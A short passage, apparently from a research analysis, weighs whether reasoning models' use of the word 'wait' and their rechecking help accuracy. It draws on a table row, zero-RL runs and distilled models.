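| Fine-tuning on solutions without doubt (Kim) | Rarer | Rarer | Falls, by an uncertain amount |

Rechecking seems to raise accuracy by a few points, though much of the rechecking is wasted. There is no good evidence that "wait" helps more than another word that leads to the same check, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to have favoured "wait" for being especially useful. This fits the 17 zero-RL runs in which accuracy rose while the word stayed nearly absent.

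The losses in distilled models don't point the other way, since those models had learned "wait" by copying it.
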